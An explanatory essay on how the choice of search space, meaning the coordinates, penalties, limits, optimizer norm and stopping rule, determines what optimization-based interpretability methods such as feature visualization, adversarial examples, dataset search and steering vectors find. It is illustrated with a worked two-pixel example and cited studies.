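# How the choice of search space decides what optimization-based interpretability finds

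## What is an optimization-based explanation, and what is its search space?

In an optimization-based explanation, a researcher uses an optimizer to study a trained neural network and treats the result as a fact about the network. An optimizer is a program that adjusts a set of numbers step by step to make some chosen quantity as large as possible. The numbers may describe an image, a prompt, a small change to a photograph, or a vector added to the network's internal state. The researcher might conclude that the resulting image shows what a neuron detects, or that the resulting prompt brings out a certain behaviour. Several of the best-known methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, work this way.

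The result depends on both the network and the search, meaning everything the researcher chose apart from the network. The search space is the part of the search that determines which results are possible and how easily the optimizer reaches each one. Researchers cannot tell from the image or prompt alone how much of it came from the network and how much from the search.

### Exciting one unit

An image classification network passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones, using weights fixed during training. A unit is anything whose activation is a single number: a neuron, a channel (one detector applied across the whole image), or a direction in activation space. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, define activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations, so each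 neuron is an axis and a mixture of neurons is a direction.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give a simple case. The network is CaffeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the unit is its output for "bell pepper". The search starts from random noise, 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or about 155,000 adjustable numbers. For each number one can compute how fast the activation would rise if that number went up slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. Moving every pixel a little way along the gradient gives an image that excites the unit more, and repeating the step is gradient ascent:

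x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, a is the activation and ε is the step size. The objective is the quantity being maximized, in this case a. Each step changes the image but not the weights.

The final image excites the unit strongly, and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise. If the researcher adds a penalty for roughness, the same unit in the same network may produce pieces of shiny green pepper scattered over the picture. The picture is consistent with both explanations that Nguyen and colleagues suggest for the scattering. The network may have learned only the local parts of a pepper and not the whole, or changing pixels separately may make it easy to produce more parts but hard to assemble them.

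Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current image, so it can end at a local maximum, an image better than all its close neighbours even though a better one may exist elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the starting point, but it is less clear how much. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the results depend heavily on the initial image, while Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often lead to similar pictures. Both can be true, because random noise images are much alike, whereas a search that starts from a real photograph may end at nearly the same photograph with a new label.

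The researcher must also decide when to stop. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) lists the step size and the maximum number of updates among the settings to choose. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their images, but found that gradient descent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. A published visualization may therefore show only how far the optimization had got when the researcher stopped it.

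### The general form

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how each subsequent layer reads from a running total, which they call the residual stream, and adds its output back in.

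With that in place, one expression covers searches in both kinds of network:

maximise f(g(u)) − λR(u)

The optimizer adjusts u, a set of numbers. The map g, or parameterization, turns u into a candidate: an image, a prompt, or a vector. The model computes the number f from the candidate. R is a penalty, or regularizer, and λ sets its weight. Nguyen and colleagues write almost the same formula for searches in which g is an image generator that produces an image from a short code. When g returns u unchanged and λ is zero, the formula reduces to maximizing f directly over pixels.

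| Method | Numbers adjusted, u | Candidate, g(u) | Model quantity, f | Typical limit or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Pixels, frequencies or a generator's code | An image | Activation of a unit | Penalty on roughness or on unlikely images |
| Adversarial example | A change to each pixel | The original image plus the change | Error on the correct label | The change stays within a permitted set |
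| Prompt search | A choice of tokens, or freely adjustable embedding vectors (a soft prompt) | A prompt | Probability of a behaviour, or activation of a unit | Vocabulary, length, sometimes fluency |
| Steering vector | Entries of a vector | A vector added to the activations | Log probability of a target text | Layer, size and dimension of the vector |

The function f comes from the model, and the researcher chooses g, R, λ, the start and the stopping rule. The researcher also has to choose which of the network's many quantities to use as f. For a class such as "bell pepper", the candidates include the class's raw score and its probability, which the network computes from the raw scores of all the classes. An optimizer can raise the probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image look any more like a pepper. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from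 the raw score, though they are unsure whether this is the reason.

### What is allowed, how it is described, what is favoured

Three kinds of choice determine the search space. The feasible set contains every candidate the optimizer may return. The parameterization determines the coordinates in which the optimizer moves among them. The regularizer biases the search toward some candidates over others.

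Adversarial examples show how one consideration can enter either as a limit or as a preference. These are inputs changed so that the model's output changes while a person's judgement should not. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set S of permitted changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a given amount, and look for the change in S that raises the classifier's error most. Size decides there what is feasible, and within S a large change costs no more than a small one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had put the problem the other way round. They wanted the smallest change r that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label l. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised

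c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range, and searched for a value of c at which the label flips. With the signs reversed this is the general form, where c plays the part of λ and |r| the part of R. Size has become a preference.

The choice of coordinates is easier to overlook because it need not exclude any images. Pixel values and frequencies can describe exactly the same images, but the direction of steepest ascent differs between them, so gradient ascent can follow a different path and end at a different image. Rescaling the gradient steps (preconditioning) has the same effect.

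In practice, a single decision often changes both the coordinates and the feasible set. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani et al., 2022) searches for the vector that makes a frozen model most likely to produce a given sentence. In the small version of GPT-2, internal vectors have 768 entries. The optimizer may adjust all 768 directly, or it may adjust a shorter vector that a fixed random matrix expands to 768. The matrix is an example of g. It changes the coordinates, and it also shrinks the feasible set, because a shorter vector can reach only a random subspace of the full space.

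When the search is over prompts, the search space can be an explicit list. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) assembles inputs that might activate "dead" features, which are directions that never seem to activate on ordinary text. The inputs are 150 generated sentences, single tokens, and 250 random pairs of tokens. A feature that needs a long, specific sequence of words could fail to activate on any of them.

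Other papers divide the search differently. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the change of variables, the random restart and the optimizer as parts of an attack that can be swapped independently. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the object of study, the constraint and the sampling method.

### Model-sensitive and search-invariant

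A finding about a model should be model-sensitive, meaning that it changes when we replace the model with a relevantly different one. It should also be search-invariant, meaning that it stays the same when we replace the search that produced it with another reasonable one.

Suppose a visitor looks for the best restaurant in a town by trying every place within ten minutes' walk of the station. The answer is model-sensitive because it would change in another town. It is not search-invariant because a visitor who started from the harbour would choose a different restaurant. Both visitors judged the food correctly, but either would be wrong to call their choice "the best restaurant in town" without saying where they searched.

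Which models count as relevantly different depends on the claim. The crudest replacement is a network with random weights. An explanation that looks the same for that network can hardly describe what the original learned in training. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) makes this comparison for text classifiers and reports surprising deviations from the expected behaviour. A subtler replacement is a network of similar design with different training data. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial images also fooled networks they had trained from scratch on a separate set of examples. Such an image is better evidence about the whole family of networks than about one in particular.

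Search-invariance can hold for one part of a result and fail for another. Mądry and colleagues took individual test images and, for each, started 100,000 climbs from random points within the permitted set. The climbs reached similar errors, without extreme outliers. But the changes that produced those errors were at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, and the distances between them were close to those between random points in the set. So the finding that a change of this size can raise the error this far holds across starting points, but the particular pattern found depends on where the climb starts. The experiment varied only the starting point, so it doesn't show whether another kind of optimizer would reach much higher errors. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no optimizer relying on gradients alone would do so.

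### Searching a dataset

Many researchers do without gradient ascent and look through a collection of real images or sentences for those that activate a unit most. This feels like plain observation. It is the same maximisation over a shorter list, as the formula in Szegedy and colleagues makes clear:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, for x in I

Here φ(x) stands for the activations of a layer, eᵢ picks out unit i, and I is a set of images that the network did not see in training. The feasible set is I, and u is a position in the list of images. The search always finds the best candidate, but only among the images that somebody happened to collect.

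Dataset search returns real examples, which are easy to recognize, and Olah and colleagues put it at the strong end of the range from weak to strong regularization. But things that occur together in the world also occur together in the results. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The usual nine top images may also show only one of several kinds of input that the unit responds to.

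A common theme among a unit's top images does not by itself show that the unit is a natural part of the network's workings. When Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction, the top images again shared an obvious theme. Olah and colleagues later found that random directions were often interpretable, though less often than single neurons.

Zhou and colleagues treat dataset search as keeping every image whose activation exceeds a threshold. For rare features, most of these images are only just above the threshold, so moving it slightly can change many of the examples. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they compared this hard cut-off with a soft rule that weights candidates smoothly by activation. The same small rise in the target level shifted the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as far under the hard cut-off as under the soft rule. The toy problem does not establish how large the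 effect is for real images.

The choice of collection can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google released in 2018 and found that a single neuron may seem to encode one simple concept when it in fact encodes something far more complex. The same illusion occurs with directions, which are linear combinations of neurons. They trace it partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to common corpora (bodies of text), which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A corpus is a feasible set, so if it holds only one of the kinds of sentence that strongly activate a neuron, the top examples will share a simple theme, and a second corpus may suggest a different concept for the same neuron. Looking at several corpora before naming what a neuron encodes is an easy precaution.

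The same concern applies to newer tools such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers commonly have one language model describe each feature from the text that activates it most, and another score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this for the same features with each of four corpora: the Pile, C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between features. For the small model Pythia-160M, the share was between 3 and 15 per cent, depending on the scoring method, and they count anything under 50 per cent as poor.

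A feature may be specific to one domain, in which case a different score on Wikipedia is not an error. But domain specificity does not explain the difference between the Pile and C4. Under one scoring method, the ten best-scoring features on each dataset overlapped less than chance would predict.

Scores may be unstable even if each corpus suggests the same concept. The descriptions were worded fairly similarly across corpora, with an average similarity of 0.84, where identical texts score 1. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because descriptions of unrelated features, written by the same model to the same instructions, would probably resemble each other too. Scores also varied between random draws from a single corpus. For one feature, five draws gave nearly identical descriptions with scores from −0.18 to 0.73, so much of the instability must come from the sentences used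 for scoring. The corpus also determines which features a researcher can study at all. Of the 258 sampled Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, 43 had no example in the Wikipedia sample.

One remedy is to write new inputs instead of collecting them. *From Input to Output* (2026) places candidate tokens one at a time in short fixed templates and records how strongly a feature responds. For one feature, the strongest trigger was "endforeach", a keyword that closes a loop in the programming language PHP. The word was missing from the feature's stored examples on Neuronpedia, a public site where many researchers look up such examples. It may well occur in the underlying corpus, but someone using only the stored examples would not have seen it. The templates also form a feasible set, and they would not reveal a feature that responds only to something built up over several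 paragraphs.

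## What can a change of coordinates alter?

A change of coordinates can alter the path an optimizer takes, but not which candidate is best. It also changes what counts as "small" or "probable", which matters when a search includes a size limit, a penalty or a prior.

A unit that sees only two pixels is enough to show all of this. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the pixels, and let the unit compute

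a = x₁ − 0.8 x₂

Its activation is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark. Now describe the same images by the sum and the difference of the pixels:

s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The sum measures brightness and the difference measures contrast. Dividing by √2 makes this a plain rotation of the axes, so all distances stay as they were. Then stretch one axis. The optimizer adjusts two numbers, u_s and u_d, with

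s = u_s and d = 0.1 u_d

To change the contrast by 1, the optimizer must now change u_d by 10. Every two-pixel image still has exactly one description in u.

### The maxima stay where they are

Suppose each pixel can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The feasible set is a square, and its best image is (1, 0), with an activation of 1. In the u coordinates, the square becomes a long, thin diamond. The best image is still the same image, now written as u_s = 0.71 and u_d = 7.07.

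A change of coordinates cannot change how any objective a ranks the candidates. If x = g(u), the search in u maximises a(g(u)), which has the same value at u as a has at x. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) show in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* that g need not be one-to-one, as long as it produces every candidate in the feasible set and nothing outside it.

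Local maxima carry over too if g is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, because neighbours stay neighbours. But if several values of u can describe the same candidate, new local maxima can appear. Levin and colleagues give the example of a curve that crosses itself, where the objective peaks at the crossing along one strand but runs uphill through it along the other. The crossing is not a local maximum, because one can switch strands and keep climbing. But in coordinates that separate the strands, an optimizer on the first strand stops at the crossing. They prove that a map creates no such false peaks, whatever the objective, exactly when it is "open", meaning that all the candidates close to g(u) have descriptions close to u. Some common maps are not open, including the usual way of building a low-rank matrix from two smaller ones.

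An optimizer can also get stuck at a point that is not even a local maximum. The change of coordinates x = u³ is one-to-one and keeps every maximum, but the slope of x with respect to u is zero at u = 0. Gradient ascent on u that starts there never moves, even if raising x would raise the activation.

### The path changes

Let J be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each entry of u. By the chain rule, the gradient in u is Jᵀ∇a, where ∇a is the gradient in pixels. A small step of size ε along it moves the image by

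Δx ≈ ε J Jᵀ ∇a

whereas ordinary gradient ascent in pixels would move it by ε∇a. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, derive this expression for searches that run in the coordinates of an image generator. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix such as J Jᵀ is preconditioning, so a search in new coordinates is a preconditioned search in the old ones.

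In the example, the activation in terms of sum and difference is a = (0.2 s + 1.8 d)/√2, so the first step in pixel space changes the difference nine times as much as the sum. In u, the slope along u_d is a tenth as steep as the slope along d, and each unit of u_d moves d by only a tenth of a unit. Together, these two factors make the change in the difference 100 times smaller, so the first step changes the sum about 11 times as much as the difference.

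The slopes are 1 for the first pixel and −0.8 for the second, so the pixel search brightens the first and darkens the second. The search in u is a pixel search with a blurred gradient, because J Jᵀ replaces each slope with 0.505 of itself plus 0.495 of its neighbour's, which is nearly the average of the two. The slopes become 0.109 and 0.091, so both pixels get brighter.

With a linear unit on a square, both searches can still arrive at (1, 0), but they may end at different points when there are several local maxima. Adding (x₂ − 0.5)² to the unit, so that it computes x₁ − 0.8 x₂ + (x₂ − 0.5)², gives it two local maxima on the square, one at (1, 0) with an activation of 1.25 and one at (1, 1) with 0.45. Both searches start at mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), where the added term has no slope, so their first steps are the same as before. With small steps, the pixel search ends at (1, 0) and the search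 in u ends at (1, 1), where running it for longer would not help. *Feature Visualization* says that preconditioning stretches and shrinks the basins of attraction, the regions from which an optimizer runs to a given local optimum, without moving the optima.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the effect of changing coordinates to a usually unstated assumption about the metric, the rule for measuring the length of a small step. Which direction is steepest depends on this rule. Plain gradient ascent measures length as if all coordinates were perpendicular and had the same scale. Someone who switches from x to u and runs the same code applies that rule to u, which amounts to using a different rule for x. Writing the metric down and converting it along with everything else removes the effect. In the example, this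 means multiplying the u_d part of each step by 100, and the search in u then retraces the pixel path exactly. For curved maps, the match is exact only in the limit of small steps.

Kristiadi and colleagues show that every metric on a network's weights gives consistent results if one converts it properly when the coordinates change. The same argument applies to any space an optimizer moves through. Consistency alone is therefore no reason to choose one metric over another, such as distances between pixels over distances between anything else.

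### Steepest under which norm?

A norm is a measure of the size of a vector, and "steepest" means the greatest rise for a step of a given size. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, use this definition to compare the optimizers that people use to train networks. Turned from descent to ascent, their rule is to choose the step Δ that maximises

∇a · Δ − ‖Δ‖²/(2η)

where η controls the step size. The solution separates into a direction and a length. The direction is the vector of norm 1 along which the activation rises fastest, and the length is η times that rate of rise. For the original two-pixel unit, four norms give four different directions:

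| Size of a step | Best step of size 1, as (x₁, x₂) | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length in pixels | (0.78, −0.62) | Mostly contrast |
| Largest change to either pixel | (1, −1) | Contrast only |
| Sum of the changes to both pixels, ignoring sign | (1, 0) | Only the first pixel changes |
| Euclidean length in u | (0.57, 0.48) | Mostly brightness |

All four steps raise the activation, and each is the steepest by its own measure.

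The choice of optimizer is partly a choice of norm. Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Bernstein and Newhouse point out that without the running averages, only the sign of each entry remains, and stepping against those signs is steepest descent under the largest-change norm, which measures a step by its largest change to any coordinate. They add that the choice of norm in existing methods is implicit and rather haphazard.

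Rotating the axes has no effect on plain gradient ascent, because J Jᵀ is then the identity. A search over the frequencies of an image follows the same path as a search over its pixels unless the researcher also rescales the frequencies or uses an optimizer that treats each coordinate separately. A sign step, however, depends on the rotation. In pixels it produces pure contrast. In s and d it raises both by the same amount, which brightens the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged. In u it changes the sum 10 times as much as the difference.

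For a matrix, another option is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The steepest step under this norm moves by the same amount along every independent direction in the gradient matrix, however weak the gradient is in some of them. Apte, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use such steps in *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* to train language models of 125 million and 772 million parameters without fixing the length of training in advance. Their method matched or beat a carefully tuned version of Adam, while an earlier method of the same type with Adam-style steps had not. They also added momentum and rescaled the steps for each neuron, so the improvement may not be due to the norm alone.

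### Stopping early

Two searches that take different paths to the same maximum give different results if a researcher stops them early. In the linear unit example, both searches start at mid-grey, with a step size of 0.01 for the pixel search and 1 for the search in u. If a step leaves the square, the optimizer moves to the nearest point in the square, as measured in that search's coordinates. Both searches reach (1, 0) on step 63.

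After ten steps the pixel search is at (0.60, 0.42), and the search in u is at (1.00, 0.83). The first image has some contrast and average brightness, while the second consists of two bright pixels. The second image is more misleading, but we can't tell this from the activations, which are 0.26 for the first and 0.33 for the second. The search in u first raises the brightness, which is easy in its coordinates, until the first pixel reaches its maximum. It then slowly darkens the second pixel over the remaining 58 steps.

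How the optimizer handles the limits of the pixel range also affects what it finds. If the optimizer in u clipped each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, it would move to (1, 1) and stay there, although that image has an activation of 0.2 and is not a local maximum.

It is hard to tell what a preconditioner has done, because published image searches often stop before they converge. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local optima. With every other regularizer turned off, preconditioning seemed to reduce fine-grained noise, which suggests that it does lead to different optima, but ordinary gradient descent might have produced similar images if run longer.

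A change of coordinates can also alter the result of a search that stops early, as soon as it reaches a target value. Dombrowski and colleagues took a photograph of a face that a classifier labelled "not blond" and followed the gradient until the classifier gave "blond" a probability of about 0.99. They did this once in pixels and once in the coordinates of a normalizing flow, an invertible network trained on images of the same kind, keeping the classifier, photograph and target the same. The pixel search added what looks like unstructured noise, while the flow search made a recognisable change to the person's appearance. Because the flow is invertible, its coordinates can in principle represent the noisy image too. The results differed because many images meet the target and each search returned the first one on its path. However, the realistic image also depends on what the flow learned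 about faces in training, so it is not evidence about the classifier alone.

### Maps that miss some candidates

So far, every image could be described in u. If some images can't be, the feasible set changes and the guarantee about maxima no longer applies. If we remove u_d from the example, the optimizer can adjust only the sum, so it can produce only images with two equal pixels. The best of these in the square is (1, 1), with an activation of 0.2, and even a careful search will return it. A researcher who did not know about the restriction might conclude that the unit detects brightness.

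Image generators with a short code as input are maps of this kind. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the search first encodes a photograph as a short vector z and then repeats the update

z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

where G is the generator, f is the output of the model under study and the gradient is with respect to z. The generator reproduces the photograph only approximately, so the search starts from a slightly different picture as well as being limited to what G can draw. Dombrowski and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Unless training is perfect and the code has exactly the right number of dimensions, some information is lost.

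A badly scaled coordinate can be almost as restrictive as a missing one. Let d = c·u_d, where c = 0.1 in the example so far. At a given step size, the search in u needs 1/c² times as many steps as the pixel search to get from mid-grey to (1, 0), which is 100 times as many for c = 0.1 and a million times as many for c = 0.001. With c that small, the search will in practice stop before it reaches the maximum, even though the maximum is still in the feasible set. A larger step size can make up for this when the unit is linear, as it did above. With a curved objective, a step size large enough for the slow direction may overshoot in the fast one.

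### Penalties, limits and the most probable candidate

Suppose the researcher drops the square and measures brightness from mid-grey, so that 0 is grey and negative values are darker. The image then needs another limit to keep it from growing without end, commonly a norm of at most 1. Because the unit is linear, the best image under such a limit is also the steepest step under the same norm. The best image is (0.78, −0.62) if the Euclidean length of x is at most 1, and (0.57, 0.48) if the Euclidean length of u is at most 1. The same unit looks like a contrast detector in the first case and a brightness detector in the second. Limiting the length of a steering vector also requires choosing the coordinates in which to measure it.

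A penalty has the same effect. Subtracting ½λ|x|² from the activation gives a maximum at (1, −0.8)/λ, while subtracting ½λ|u|² gives one at (0.109, 0.091)/λ. Running the optimizer longer won't bring these together, because the two objectives have different maxima. The change of penalty alone causes the difference. In u, the original |x|² equals u_s² + 0.01 u_d², and a researcher who searches in u with that penalty gets the original answer. The answer changes if the researcher instead uses the simpler-looking |u|², which omits the factor of 0.01.

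The study of counterfactuals by Dombrowski and colleagues shows that how we measure the size of a change can matter for real images. The noisy and realistic images were indistinguishable in their pixel distance from the original photographs, but the noisy ones were farther away in the flow's coordinates. A limit on distance in the flow's coordinates would therefore favour the realistic images, while a limit on pixel distance would treat both kinds alike.

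A penalty and a preconditioner are easy to confuse because both can take the form of a blur. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) compares blurring the gradient before each step with blurring the whole image after each step. Blurring the gradient changes the metric, while blurring the image is equivalent to a penalty on roughness and acts repeatedly on the results of earlier steps. Suppose the blur in the two-pixel example keeps the sum and cuts the difference to a hundredth. Blurring the gradient then adds a little contrast at every step, and the contrast builds up. Blurring the image instead removes nearly all the contrast each time, so the total contrast never gets much beyond what it was after one step.

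Baust and colleagues compared smoothing only the gradient with smoothing the image, running each for 160 steps on the "king crab" class of an image classifier called VGG19. Smoothing only the gradient gave just fine detail, while smoothing the image gave both coarse and fine structure. In a second experiment, they reconstructed 1,000 images from a layer of one network and checked whether another network could still classify them. For reconstructions from VGG19, 43.5 per cent were classified correctly with only the gradient smoothed, against 13.8 per cent with both the gradient and the image smoothed. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, smoothing both did better, with 10.4 per cent correct against 4.5 per cent.

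A change of coordinates can also alter the result of a search that uses a prior, which is a probability distribution over candidates. Such a search often looks for the most probable candidate. For a continuous quantity, this means the point of highest density, and density is probability per unit of length, so it depends on the scale. Suppose log x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of log x is highest at 0, which corresponds to x = 1, but the density of x is highest at x = 0.37. The distribution is the same in both cases, so the probability that x lies between 0.5 and 2 is 51 per cent on either scale. But equal lengths on the log scale cover shorter stretches of x as x gets smaller, which packs the probability more densely there and moves the peak to a smaller x.

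*Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators* (Druilhet and Marin, 2007) gives a more startling example. An event has an unknown probability θ, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, and it occurs in a single trial. The most probable value of θ is now 1, but the most probable value of the logarithm of the odds corresponds to θ = 2/3. The most probable value of the odds, θ/(1 − θ), corresponds to θ = 1/3, which would suggest that the event is less likely than not, even though it occurred in the only trial. The data and the prior are the same in all three cases, and the conversions between scales are correct.

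A correctly converted density keeps its peak at the same image when J is the same everywhere, as in the two-pixel example, but when J varies from place to place, even a correct conversion moves the peak. A researcher can keep the peak in place by treating the density in x as an ordinary penalty function and carrying its values over to u unchanged, but "most probable" is then still defined by the density in x.

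One proposed solution is to measure density against something other than length. Jermyn (2005) argues in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* that a well-defined problem must have an answer that does not depend on coordinates, and uses a metric on the space to get such an answer. Druilhet and Marin choose the Jeffreys measure, which counts a stretch of parameter values as long if its two ends are easy to tell apart from data. The answer in their example is then θ = 3/4 on all three scales. Responding to the general line of argument, Kristiadi and colleagues say this measure has no special status, since any metric gives a consistent answer if it is transformed along with the coordinates. The Jeffreys measure also needs a statistical model that links the parameter to data, and Druilhet and Marin note that the measure does not exist for many important problems. A prior over images does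 not come with such a model, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a small difference between two images.

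## How do image coordinates and penalties shape a feature visualization?

A single unit in a network can produce static, a repeated pattern or something close to a photograph, depending on the coordinates and penalties of the search. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early demonstration by searching one classifier, AlexNet, with two different descriptions of an image. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

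Their optimizer was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It changes an existing image at random and keeps the new version if AlexNet gives it higher confidence for some class than it gave any earlier image for that class. Under the direct encoding, the algorithm starts from noise and changes the pixel values independently. Under the indirect encoding, it changes a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The network's nodes compute functions such as sines and Gaussians. A sine of the vertical position repeats a pattern from top to bottom, and a Gaussian of the horizontal position makes the left half mirror the right, so a single change to the network can alter the whole image in an orderly way.

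After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding produced static with a median confidence of 21.59 per cent, though the images for 45 classes reached at least 99 per cent. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11 per cent after only 5,000 generations, with regular patterns that people could not recognize as the target class. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence for photographs it classifies correctly is 86.7 per cent.

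Apart from rounding, the direct encoding can describe every image that the indirect one can, so its best image must score at least as well. Its low median on AlexNet reflects how hard that image is to reach by changing pixels at random, and does not show that AlexNet scores patterns higher than static. Gradient ascent on pixels reached 99.99 per cent and produced a third kind of image. On a small network for handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, the direct one with static and the indirect one with strokes.

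Some of the regularity comes from AlexNet. When Nguyen and colleagues removed extra copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly. The encoding also shapes the images. They trained a new network with an additional class for these fooling images, then tested it on 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same encoding on a website. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the encoding itself.

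### Where the static comes from

Olah and colleagues trace much of the fine-grained noise in unregularized searches to layers that shrink the image, either by moving a detector across it several pixels at a time or by keeping one number per block of pixels, though they do not think this is the whole explanation. The gradient passing back through such a layer reaches some pixels more strongly than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and every step adds this pattern to the image. In a long enough search, some of what the unit normally detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates.

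The noisy image does excite the unit, so it is a valid solution to the optimization problem. Researchers suppress the noise because they want to know how the unit behaves on images that occur in practice. *Feature Visualization* orders the methods for doing this from weak to strong regularization: penalties on high frequencies, random transformations, learned models of images, and a search through real photographs. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but gives images unlike those the network normally receives. Strong regularization gives more realistic images but can introduce misleading correlations.

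Total variation, a common penalty, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step acts instead like a penalty on the squares of those differences. Suppose the brightness rises from 0 to 1 across an edge. If it rises in a single jump, both penalties equal 1. If it rises in ten equal steps, total variation is still 1, but the squared penalty is only 0.1. Blurring therefore favours soft edges, so soft outlines in a blurred visualization are not evidence that the unit doesn't respond to sharp ones. Total variation doesn't favour soft edges over sharp ones, but it still heavily penalizes fine texture, where the brightness repeatedly rises and falls.

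A penalty can also determine whether a picture reveals a bias in the network. In the "king crab" experiment described earlier, Baust and colleagues found that smoothing the image itself produced pictures that also showed people in the background holding the crab, as in some ImageNet photographs. A researcher who had smoothed only the gradient could have missed the association between the crab and people.

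### Random transformations

Another way to suppress noise is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. The search then maximises an average,

E[f(τ(x))]

where τ is a random transformation and f is the activation.

A unit might add the brightness of the odd-numbered columns of pixels and subtract that of the even-numbered ones. It responds most to stripes one pixel wide, and shifting that image by one pixel turns the highest activation into the lowest. If the image is shifted randomly during optimization, with odd and even shifts equally likely, the unit's average activation is zero for every image, apart from border effects, so the optimizer has no gradient to follow. Random shifts are useful if such precise patterns are irrelevant to the researcher's question, but they would prevent the optimizer from finding the stripes that activate this unit most.

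### Frequencies and decorrelated colours

Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Photographs have much more energy in the coarse waves. Olah and colleagues let the optimizer adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. Changing a coarse coordinate by one unit then alters the picture far more than changing a fine one by the same amount. If one wave has a tenth of the scale of another, plain gradient ascent moves it a hundredth as fast, by the calculation in the previous section. Adam cancels most of the effect of the gradient's size, so it moves the smaller-scale wave about a tenth as fast as the other.

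Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and chose colour coordinates that remove them. The optimizer can still reach strong, unusual colours, but statistics from real photographs now determine which colour changes are easy for it to make.

They ran their usual 2,560 steps with Adam in these coordinates, at a learning rate of 0.05, and applied the following transformations at each step:

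1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Searching with Adam in ordinary pixels probably favors noise, so it isn't a neutral baseline for judging this recipe. Olah and colleagues compared directions of steepest ascent and found that measuring a step by its largest change to any pixel increases high frequencies, while using decorrelated coordinates reduces them. Adam roughly follows the first of these directions. Comparing an Adam search in pixels with a search over frequencies therefore probably compares two searches with opposite biases.

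Olah and colleagues left open whether their preconditioner only speeds up the search or also determines which image it finds, and later work has not settled the question. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, from 2025, still describes frequency coordinates as only "potentially" altering the basins of attraction. One test would be to take a finished image from the frequency search and continue optimizing it in pixels with small steps. If noise grows, the frequency search had stopped short of a maximum, and running it longer might have spoiled the image. If the image stays the same, the search had reached a local maximum, so running it longer would not have changed the result.

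The choice of coordinates can change how a visualization looks without removing the information that identifies the unit. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method for recovering the objective from a finished image. The researchers tested it on images made by searching over pixels, frequencies, and frequencies scaled to favour coarse waves. The images looked notably different, but the method recovered the objective equally well from each. Unlike a person looking at the image, however, the method has access to the network.

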